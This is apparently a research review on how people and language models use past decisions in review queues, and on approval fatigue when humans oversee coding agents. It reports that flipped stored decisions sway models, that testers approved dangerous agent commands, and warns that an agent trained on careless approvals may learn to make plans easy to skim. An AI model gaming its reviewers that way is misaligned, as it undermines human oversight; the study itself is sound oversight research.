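The gains of 16 to 23 points are large, but the samples are small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments, and the study aimed for three people per method. With exactly three people, the 23.3-point gain would be seven decisions out of 30. A strict correction for five comparisons would leave at most one of the four gains significant. But a language model that followed the same procedure gained 20.8 to 32.9 points over rules in the same four groups, and again showed no significant gain in r/AmItheAsshole. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the gains, although the model used the same datasets and answer key.

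The participants judged comments and posts from scratch rather than checking an AI system's output, and they saw no flag or score on the screen. They did not have to be moderators to take part. The results should apply best to moderators who review flagged posts, and less well to radiologists or people who approve an AI agent's actions.

### Showing precedents without binding the reviewer

People in four groups went through 15 similar cases one by one and said which were relevant, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only read the rules. So a tool that displays similar cases and leaves the rest to the reviewer may improve accuracy very little. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small experiment can easily miss a real improvement, and Chen and Zhang do not report a direct test of binding decisions against free ones. However, both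 sets of decisions came from the same people judging the same items, so any gap must arise between marking the precedents and making the final decision.

One plausible reason is that people have their own views about what a community should allow, and go back to them when asked for a verdict. In the toxicity task, the scoring may also have played a part. A free rating counted as correct only if it matched the exact whole number, whereas the precedents already carried the group's average ratings. Someone who rates everything a point too high would often miss with a free rating but could still pick the right precedents. The scoring can't explain the gains in keep-or-remove decisions.

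Experiments with judges also suggest that professionals who are free to decide give a supplied precedent little weight. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international criminal case. They randomly assigned each judge a precedent that disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant, and its effect was barely detectable. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, an experiment with US federal judges, a weak precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

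*Judge AI* (2026) reports that when the experiment was repeated with law students, they followed the precedent more than the judges had, and a sympathetic defendant influenced them less. Deciding an appeal with briefs and a trial judgment is a much bigger task than making a review decision. Still, a policy team should probably expect new reviewers to follow supplied precedents more than experienced ones do, and should not trust its intuition about how much the precedents will affect decisions.

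The r/AmItheAsshole group showed the opposite pattern. Its free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than its decisions under rules, and binding the same people to their precedents lowered accuracy by 16.7 points compared with free decisions. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because the community's moderators tend to be lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as stories that look made up, while case law grounding is meant to help with ambiguity. The moderators' leniency could explain why binding precedents did not help much, but not why free decisions improved.

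Perhaps reading 15 past cases taught participants how lenient the community was, and they applied that lesson to comments with no good match among the cases. Their criterion would then have moved closer to the moderators', while the vote was based only on the cases they had marked. Hit and false-alarm rates would help test this idea, but Chen and Zhang report only accuracy. Chance may also have played a part, since the group judged only three batches of comments. An organisation considering making precedents binding can collect both kinds of decision in a trial, as Chen and Zhang did, and see which does better on its own cases.

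### When the recorded decisions are wrong

Chen and Zhang's precedents and test cases came from the same datasets. If the moderators of r/Games had wrongly removed a certain type of comment, the mistake would appear in both the precedents and the answer key, and a participant who repeated it would score as accurate. The experiment therefore measured how faithfully people reproduced a group's past decisions. Reproducing those decisions is a reasonable aim for a community's norms, since there may be no standard beyond what its moderators and members accept. Whether a medical scan shows a bleed, however, doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers decided.

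The choice of answer key can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to check 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI classifier. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help, a significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays independently and, after discussion, considered 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

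The classifier was trained on labels from the same source as the original answer key, so a student could score a point by agreeing with an error found in both. The panel's grades are not definitive either, because its members often disagreed before they met. But nearly half the X-rays that the panel would not classify had a firm yes or no in the original labels. A case store should therefore let reviewers record a case as unsettled, and the tool should not use such cases as binding precedents.

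Moderation records have a different problem because moderators frequently undo each other's decisions. *The Gray Area* (2026) covers about 578,000 disputed moderation cases on Reddit, 46% of which involved at least one bot. Human moderators typically reversed the bots' first decisions, which were too often removals. When two people disagreed, the more experienced moderator tended to correct the less experienced one. A store that copied the first action in each case would contain many removals that somebody later reversed, so it is safer to save the final decision after the appeal period ends.

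Binding precedents can also multiply a single mistake. If the tool saves every decision that followed a precedent as a new case, a wrong removal becomes the closest precedent for the next similar post, and that post's removal becomes another precedent. Before long, most of the similar cases in the store are removals, although only one person judged the question without being bound by a precedent. To prevent this, the tool could supply only decisions made without a binding precedent, or count all the decisions based on one case as a single vote.

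### Flipping recorded decisions in tests of language models

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far wrong recorded decisions spread to new ones. They tested language models, not people, on refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. They chose 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed each one alongside three near-copies with a few facts changed.

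In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes of showering. Three near-copies of the request had facts that called for denial: the only problem was a shower head that sprayed to one side, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour, or they complained three weeks after leaving. DeepSeek approved the original request in none of six attempts when these cases were marked "deny", and in six of six when they were marked "approve".

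| Recorded decision on the three past cases | Requests approved, if the past cases' facts call for approval | Requests approved, if their facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 39.1 points on average. When Yao and colleagues told the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, the effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. The effect depended on the past cases closely resembling the request. Near-copies of a different request under the same policy moved approvals by only 6.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, flipping every stored decision moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the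 flipped ones.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, by 11 to 36 points. The largest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no positive effect, but the facts of the past cases still influenced them. When past cases were shown without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often if the facts of those cases called for approval than if they called for denial, by 13 to 41 points. For example, ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no running water. Even retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered Opus's and Sol's agreement with the consensus of three human annotators, by 19.7 and 15.4 points compared with no past cases.

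Following a recorded decision is not necessarily an error. The policy did not directly settle the answer for 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, and those are the cases for which an organisation wants precedents. The results are worrying mainly because the models that followed the recorded decisions did so even when the facts of those cases called for the opposite decision.

Precedents can also change how often a system flags content without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two moderation models, Jev and Laya, by supplying them with the five most similar past posts. Jev generally became better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, but Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without distinguishing them any better. A test of human reviewers should therefore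 report discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) separately.

### Trying the same swap on reviewers

People might respond to flipped decisions quite differently from language models. The experiments with judges come closest to testing this, because they randomized which outcome the precedent supported. However, each judge saw one precedent in a long case, not several near-copies. Mamede and colleagues found that doctors who had not practised with the diseases were less accurate after a look-alike case, but those doctors were relying on memory, without an old case in front of them.

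Some evidence suggests that showing people examples helps them make decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception in written text. People did better when they saw the two most similar examples. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a classifier also helped, but so did highlighting words at random. Random highlights carry no information about deception, so the examples may have helped partly by making people read more carefully. A test of supplied precedents therefore needs a control group that sees irrelevant past cases. Without one, researchers may attribute an effect to the precedents that any extra material would have had.

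A review organisation could adapt Yao and colleagues' audit for a training queue in which no decision takes effect. It would first find close calls, which reviewers approve between 25% and 75% of the time without precedents, and write near-copies whose facts clearly call for approval or rejection. For each close call, it would randomly assign each reviewer to see near-copies all marked as approved, near-copies all marked as rejected, near-copies with no decisions, irrelevant cases, or no other cases. A model can decide the same request repeatedly from a fresh start, but a reviewer will remember it, so each reviewer should see each close call only once and the comparison has to be between reviewers.

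Such a test needs more decisions than a small team can easily supply. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift in approvals from 40% to 60%, the test would need about 95 decisions per version. For a shift from 45% to 55%, it would need about 390. These figures are for independent decisions, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar, so more would be needed in practice.

The test should also include cases that the written policy clearly settles, paired with near-identical past cases that show the wrong decision. Following the past decision is a mistake in these cases, whereas on a close call it may simply be consistent. Ideally, reviewers would follow precedents on the close calls and overrule them on the clear ones. The organisation should warn reviewers that some records in the queue are false, and correct those records afterwards. Otherwise, reviewers may remember the false decisions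 and apply them to real cases.

### How many cases to show and whether to hide the decision

Chen and Zhang estimated what would have happened with fewer than 15 retrieved cases by discarding any choices participants made outside the closest one, three, five or ten. In some groups accuracy levelled off at three or five cases, but in r/Games it was still improving at ten. Results with only one or three cases were erratic, although no difference between one number of cases and the next was significant. These estimates are rough, because participants always saw all 15 cases, and people who see only five may read them more carefully.

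A manager can do the same calculation on local data. During a trial period, the tool would show reviewers 10 or 15 cases and record which ones they mark. The manager would then check how often a shorter list would have changed the outcome. The time per item also matters. Participants in both conditions spent 30 to 45 minutes on the ten-item study, or up to four and a half minutes per item, which is probably too slow for a moderation queue but reasonable for appeals.

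The closest cases may all be near-duplicates with the same decision, and these can keep an exception off the screen just as they can keep a reviewer from remembering it. The tool could reserve a place for the closest case with the opposite decision, which would make the reviewer think about how it differs from the others. I have found no test of this.

 

Reviewers who can see the past decisions may pick the precedents that lead to the outcome they already favour. The tool can prevent this by hiding each decision until the reviewer has marked which cases apply. Hiding the decisions permanently would be a mistake, because reviewers sometimes need to know the outcome to understand why a case matters. The cases would also still influence reviewers if people respond to unlabelled cases anything like the Claude and GPT models did.

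### What to record about each case

If a store of past cases holds only the text of each case and the final decision, reviewers who consult it later cannot tell how the decision came about or which other cases it should apply to.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The facts as the reviewer saw them | Information that arrived later can make a sound decision look wrong |
| The main reason for the decision | It determines which later cases the precedent covers |
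| The policy version | The tool can leave out cases from before a relevant change |
| The AI's answer, and whether the reviewer had seen it | The reviewer may simply have repeated it |
| Who decided, and any later reversal | This helps to settle conflicts between precedents |
| The precedents that the reviewer marked | An auditor can trace every decision that relied on a bad one |

In Baltay and colleagues' software, the students gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating before they saw the classifier's output, and could then change both. The software saved both versions, which provides a record of the AI's influence. If a store keeps only the final version, it mixes independent judgements with decisions that merely followed the AI. The tool may then supply the AI's past errors to reviewers as human precedents.

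Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, describe two formal models of legal precedent. The result model uses only the facts and the outcome, while the reason model also uses the decider's stated reason. For example, a moderator might keep a post that quotes a slur to criticise it, appears in a history group, and comes from an author with a clean record. Under the result model, this decision covers only later posts that have all three advantages and nothing against them except the slur. If the moderator gave the critical quotation as the reason, the reason model extends the decision to any post that quotes a slur to criticise it and has nothing else against it. Recording the reason therefore makes a precedent more useful, although a careless reason also spreads a mistake to more decisions.

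### Finding contradictory entries

The result model rests on a fortiori reasoning, which means that if a weaker case succeeded, a stronger one should too. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that a computer can run on a whole store of past cases. Someone must first specify which decision each fact supports. A past case then forces the same decision in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that decision on every fact. A past case is inconsistent if another past case forces the opposite decision.

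For example, reviewers might check refunds that an AI agent proposes. A smaller amount, a more recent purchase and a photo of the fault all count in favour of approval.

| Case | Amount | Days since purchase | Photo of the fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | 20 | No | Approved |
| B | $60 | 10 | Yes | Refused |
| C | $150 | 5 | Yes | Approved |
| D | $90 | 40 | No | Refused |

Case B is stronger than case A on every fact, yet a reviewer approved A and refused B, so the two entries contradict each other. C does not contradict B, because C involves a larger amount but a more recent purchase, and the test has no way to weigh one against the other. D is weaker than A on amount and time and no stronger on the photo, so refusing it was consistent. Two of the four entries are consistent, so the store's consistency is 50%. If the agent now proposes a $70 refund after 15 days with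 a photo, A forces approval and B forces refusal.

The test can't show which entry is wrong, or whether either is. The customer in case B may have made two earlier suspicious claims that the reviewer knew about but that are missing from the store. Once someone adds that fact, B is no longer stronger than A on every point, and the contradiction disappears.

Missing facts probably caused this problem in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024). COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its main risk scores were at most 14% consistent with the facts in a dataset that journalists had compiled. The researchers concluded that the dataset most likely lacked information the program had used, such as drug problems. The consistency check also exposed errors in how the dataset converted raw scores to a ten-point scale,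 which had apparently gone unnoticed for years.

A few extreme entries can also cause a low consistency score. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues ran the test on 5,873 records of whether defendants had actually reoffended, and only 8% were consistent. One record described a 49-year-old woman who reoffended after having no previous offences. By the a fortiori rule, everyone with a worse record should have reoffended too, so her record contradicted 2,296 others. Reoffending isn't a decision, so there is no reason for it to follow precedent. But one badly mistaken decision could also contradict many others in a case store, so it makes sense to check the entries with the most contradictions first.

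The test assumes that each fact supports the same decision whatever the other facts are. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go. In the refund example, a photo might count against a customer if it shows damage from misuse. The test is therefore better suited to finding entries for a person to examine than to correcting them automatically. The tool can also run the test before saving a new decision, and prompt the reviewer to explain any conflict while they still remember the case well.

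### Settling conflicts and retiring cases

Courts have rules for choosing between contradictory precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises a common-law principle that gives priority to the more recent decision of the higher court. In its simplified version of the English civil courts, higher courts bind lower ones, and county courts, at the bottom, bind no court. A higher court can overrule a lower court's decision, and the overruled decision then stops binding later cases.

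A review organisation could give its appeals panel this authority and treat ordinary reviewers' decisions as non-binding examples. When two ordinary reviewers disagree, the panel should decide, because automatically preferring the newer decision would let a new mistake replace an old correct decision. Di Florio and colleagues also suggest treating court decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the later court may not have had a chance to read the earlier judgment. Similarly, when two reviewers contradict each other within an hour, the second may not have been able to see the first's decision, so the conflict is weak evidence of how carefully either of them follows precedent.

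Good reasons to retire a case are that the panel has overruled it, the policy it depended on has changed, or an important fact turns out to be missing. Age alone is a poor reason, since an old exception may be the only one of its kind. The tool should stop supplying a retired case but keep the record, so that an auditor can still find the decisions that relied on it.

After a policy change, the panel can start by deciding the landmark entries again under the new policy, because in a reasonably consistent store they mark the boundary between approval and rejection. Van Woerkom and colleagues call an entry a landmark if no other entry forces its decision. Only 88 of the 5,873 reoffending records were landmarks.

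## The order and mix of cases in a review queue

When reviewers have no precedent on the screen, they have still usually just decided another case, and that decision can affect the next one even if the two are unrelated. The mix of cases matters too, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Whoever sets up the queue can change both the order and the mix, but each change has drawbacks.

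### Three effects of the preceding case

Suppose a reviewer has just rejected a terrible machine translation, and the next one is mediocre. The reviewer may judge it like the last one and mark it down, which is called assimilation, or may find that it looks good by comparison, which is called contrast. A reviewer who has rejected several translations in a row may also feel that a good one is due, and lean towards approving the next one before reading it. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a coin is more likely to land on tails after several heads.

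Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the influence of the preceding case with a regression. In simplified form,

Y_t = β₀ + β₁·Y_(t−1) + β₂·G_t

where Y_t is the person's decision or score for the current case, Y_(t−1) is the one for the case before, and G_t is the correct answer for the current case. If people judged every case on its merits, β₁ would be 0.

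| Effect | What the reviewer does after a rejection | β₁ | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Rejects more readily | Positive | Stronger when the two cases look alike |
| Contrast | Approves more readily | Negative | Stronger when the rejected output was very bad |
| Expecting a run to end | Approves more readily | Negative | Stronger after several rejections in a row |

Contrast and the expectation that a run will end both make β₁ negative. To tell them apart, researchers can look at previous cases that received the same decision but differed in quality. If contrast affects reviewers, the next output should look better after a rejected output that was terrible than after a rejected output that was only slightly faulty.

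Counting how often approvals follow approvals can mislead an auditor. Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of cases and another approves 50%, and neither is influenced by the preceding case. If they decide equally many cases and the auditor pools them, 76% of decisions after an approval are approvals, compared with 57% after a rejection. This looks like assimilation but comes entirely from the difference in leniency. The auditor should adjust for each reviewer's usual approval rate, and should calculate that rate without the current decision, because including it biases β₁, the estimated effect of the preceding decision, downwards.

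### Crowd labels, ratings and scans

Mathur and colleagues found opposite effects in different tasks. In two yes-or-no tasks, online workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, β₁ was −0.17 in the sentence task and −0.57 in the event task. These coefficients describe odds, so if a worker had a 50% chance of answering "yes" after a "no", the chance of answering "yes" after a "yes" would be 46% in the sentence task and 36% in the event task.

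Workers who rated machine translations on a 100-point scale showed assimilation instead. This task is the most relevant because the workers were judging an AI system's output. At least 15 people rated each set of 100 sentences. Workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations lower when it followed one they had scored in the bottom third than when it followed one in the top third. That gap isn't adjusted for the translation's actual quality. The regression adjusts for quality, and its coefficient of 0.030 for reliable workers implies a gap of only about 0.07. The coefficient was 0.192 for workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks.

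The effect also shrank with practice. Among the reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.015 in the last third, possibly because they needed time to settle on how to use the scale.

*Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021) found assimilation in how radiologists perceived shapes. Of the 15 radiologists recruited at a conference, 13 finished. On each of 255 trials, a blurred grey shape appeared for half a second on part of a mammogram, and the radiologist then adjusted another shape to match it. On average, their answers were pulled 13% of the way towards the previous trial's shape. The pull occurred only when the current and previous shapes were similar and close together on the screen, and it faded after one or two trials. Students showed similar results.

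The earlier task used artificial shapes, and nobody had to make a diagnosis. Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023), in *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, repeated it with realistic computer-generated mammograms and 80 people who were not radiologists. Judgments were pulled toward the previous image by 2.8 steps on a circle of 147 images, compared with an average error of 17 steps. The effect therefore occurs with realistic images too, but it is a small part of the total error.

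The memory equations would predict assimilation because they give the most recent case the most weight. They can't explain the reversals in yes-or-no tasks, and most reviewers of AI outputs make yes-or-no decisions.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Professionals also tend to alternate between yes and no. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) covers three groups, including US asylum judges, who received cases at random within each court and decided them in order of arrival. The judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, which would mean that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions. The effect was weaker among experienced judges. According to an earlier presentation by Chen and colleagues, it was about 6 points when the two applicants had the same nationality and 2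 points when they did not.

Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* describes 188 loan officers in India who reviewed six past applications in random order. The researchers knew which loans had later been repaid. One group of officers earned a fixed amount for every approval, whatever the quality of the loan, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was about 22 points, and the order of the files reversed up to 9% of decisions. Officers who lost money by approving bad loans showed no significant effect. Spending longer on a file also weakened the effect.

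Each session contained four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan, the next one really was less likely to be good. The officers did not know this, however, and the effect barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for the quality of the current loan. An organisation that puts exactly two faulty outputs in every batch would create the same pattern, and reviewers who noticed it would be right to expect a run to end.

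Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, for pitches in the same location. The difference was 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and only 0.2 points for obvious ones. The order of cases in a review queue probably also affects reviewers most on close calls.

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy over contrast as an explanation. After they controlled for whether the judge or loan officer had approved the previous case, its quality made no further difference in the direction that contrast predicts. They cannot rule out contrast, because their measures of quality were imperfect. *Gambler's Fallacy Biases Sequential Decision-Making* gives some support for the gambler's fallacy from 9.2 million taxi trips, where contrast and quotas are not plausible explanations. After a customer cancelled a booking, drivers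 were more likely to take another booking than to look for a passenger on the street.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured these three effects among people who accept or reject AI outputs. The evidence from judges is the best guide to a queue of difficult appeals, where approvals and rejections are both common. It suggests that the order of cases in such a queue would change a few decisions in a hundred. It is a poor guide to a queue in which nearly every output is sound.

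### Why reviewers miss rare faults

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the original result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners show similar patterns to novices.

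A leading explanation is that people need more evidence before they identify something as a target, and give up searching sooner when they haven't found one. A moderator might hesitate to call an ambiguous phrase harassment, or stop reading a long post before reaching the phrase.

An earlier meta-analysis found that the effect comes from a higher signal detection criterion (c), not worse discrimination (d′). Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. If d′ stays at 2.76 and misses rise to 30%, wrong rejections fall to about 1.3%. Accepting more outputs in this way suits a queue with few faults, unless a missed fault is much worse than a needless rejection. In North American breast screening, for example, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

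Feedback can change the direction of the prevalence effect. When people sort items one at a time and learn whether each answer was right, they become more reluctant to call something a target as targets get rarer. Without feedback, they may instead stretch the category to include milder examples. Caruso and colleagues describe this reversal in sorting tasks, but in search tasks a lack of feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect rather than reversing it.

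Reviewers of AI outputs often get no feedback, so a moderator who starts seeing fewer bad posts could begin removing posts that would previously have seemed acceptable. A radiologist who learns biopsy results could instead become less likely to flag suspicious spots. A manager should measure whether reviewers have become stricter or more lenient before trying to correct the change.

Reviewers can also miss a rare type of fault in a queue that contains many faults of another type. In *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for both specific objects and any member of certain categories. When the category targets made up only a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. The category targets were harder to find in general, but the difference disappeared when they were four times as common as the specific objects. A reviewer who catches many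 spelling mistakes in AI-written drafts may therefore overlook an occasional invented source.

### Rarity, tiredness and habituation

A long session of mostly sound outputs can increase misses for several reasons at once. Reviewers may tire and find it harder to concentrate on any case. They may also become habituated, having seen the same kind of prompt so often that they respond without reading it, even when wide awake. Researchers may be able to tell these effects apart using signal detection theory and the descriptions of each effect, but few experiments have compared them directly.

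| Cause | When misses rise | Likely change in d′ and c | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare faults | When the share of faulty outputs falls, even early in a shift | c rises, d′ stays similar | More faulty cases |
| Tiredness | As the session goes on, whatever the share of faults | d′ falls, c may move either way | Rest |
| Habituation | As the same kind of prompt keeps appearing | c rises and d′ falls, with faster decisions | Fewer or different prompts |

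*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the study, 908 people in the US judged whether tweets, shown in batches of 50, were hateful or offensive. The 50th tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest tiredness or boredom as the cause. But the analysis didn't compare the labels with correct answers, so it can't show whether people became less accurate or only less willing to use the labels.

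The drift may be due to chance. Everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each position had only about 60 different tweets, and milder ones may have happened to come late. The published significance tests treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although each tweet received up to 15 of them. The result is weak evidence that labelling 50 tweets tires people, but it is a good reason to give each person a different order.

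### Approving an agent's actions

People who approve an AI agent's actions work through long sessions of repetitive prompts in which faults are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term is slightly misleading, since people may stop reading prompts without being tired.

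Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a rate of 97% and suggests that a rate this high means many users approve by reflex. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, whereas a single command usually gives them less to disagree with.

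A high approval rate alone does not show careless review. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same rate but will usually catch none of the harmful ones. The published rates also leave out actions that never led to an approval prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands.

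In the most direct test so far, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after at least 50 other prompts.

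These results are strong evidence that people often approve dangerous commands. They may overstate the problem for developers working on their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It is unclear from the article whether the dangerous command was timed at random, so the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

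The drop from 17% to 5% also doesn't show why testers missed more. If they always refused 3% of harmless commands, as users do in practice, then d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if their refusals of harmless commands fell from 3% to about 0.5%, d′ stayed the same and only the criterion rose. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. The drop counts against only one explanation, the gambler's fallacy, because testers who expected a long run of approvals to end would have refused more commands.

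Rest and practice won't help reviewers when a prompt gives them little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do.

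Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter review times and fewer refusals as signs of waning attention. Either could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled or the agent has improved, so these signs should lead to a closer check rather than discipline. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They add that if a developer trains an agent on user approvals, careless approvals count as success, and the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

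### Choosing an order

Random order is a sensible default because it prevents a consistent link between a case's position and its content. Many queues start with the cases the AI rates as riskiest, so reviewers see many faults at first and very few at the end, when they are most tired. Random order delays urgent cases, so a manager could put those first and shuffle the rest.

Shuffling also separates similar cases, which should reduce the influence of one case on the next, since both assimilation among radiologists and alternation among judges were stronger between similar cases. However, *How One Microtask Affects Another* (Newell and Ruths, 2016) describes earlier research in which online workers were slower and made more mistakes just after switching to a different kind of task. A reasonable compromise is to merge near-duplicates into one decision and spread out cases that are merely similar.

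The first few cases of a session need particular care because they may affect how reviewers judge later ones. Newell and Ruths asked workers to label ten images and varied only the first five. Workers who began with pictures of food, for example, later focused on different things than workers who began with other objects. The effect on later labels was large, with 30% to 50% of the distribution of answers not overlapping between groups. Reviewers who start with ten privacy violations might similarly keep looking for them in later cases. A short, varied warm-up whose decisions don't take effect would reduce this risk and give reviewers time to settle on a standard, though they would need to be paid for the extra time.

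When several people judge the same case, each should see the queue in a different order. With a shared order, everyone sees a given translation after the same good or bad one, so averaging their scores does not remove the bias. In the translation data, averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12. Separate orders turn the bias into random noise, which averages out. They also stop two reviewers from agreeing just because the same preceding case influenced both. Using separate orders takes almost no work in software, but it does not correct any single decision, so it won't help when only one person reviews each case.

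Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Breaks should help tired reviewers, and they may also weaken the influence of the preceding case, since judges alternated their decisions more when cases were close together in time. But breaks don't change how rare the faults are or which prompts reviewers see. Rotation costs more than breaks because people need training in several tasks.

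### Changing how many cases and faults people see

Reviewers who are asked for fewer approvals can give each one more attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Choosing which five to refer is difficult. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the choice depends partly on whose judgement the system follows.

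*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of prompts. A tool can bundle related actions into one request, or the agent can ask only when its confidence is low. Bundling can make one harmful action hard to notice among many harmless ones, and relying on the agent's confidence fails when the agent is confidently wrong.

An automated check can also change the mix of cases that reach a person. Anthropic reports that its check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a team sends everything the check blocks to a person. At those rates, the person sees about 48 actions, of which 8 are harmful. The share of harmful actions among those the person sees rises from 0.1% to 17%, which should weaken both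 the low-prevalence effect and habituation. However, about two harmful actions go ahead with no human review. That would be a bad tradeoff for a reviewer who really examines every command, but a good one for a reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers and would miss eight or nine of the ten.

Managers can also raise the share of faults by adding seeded cases, whose correct decision is already known. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials through one session. Each contained a T, which the researchers pointed out afterwards. This raised the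 share of all trials with a T to 25%. With these extra trials, students found more of the Ts in the real trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that this was because the extra trials drew the students' attention to features of the letter they had seen most often, without making them search more thoroughly. Seeding a queue with invented sources will therefore probably help reviewers notice invented sources, but not leaked personal data. Seeded faults should cover every serious type, including types that have not yet occurred.

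Other methods have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only short runs of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image.

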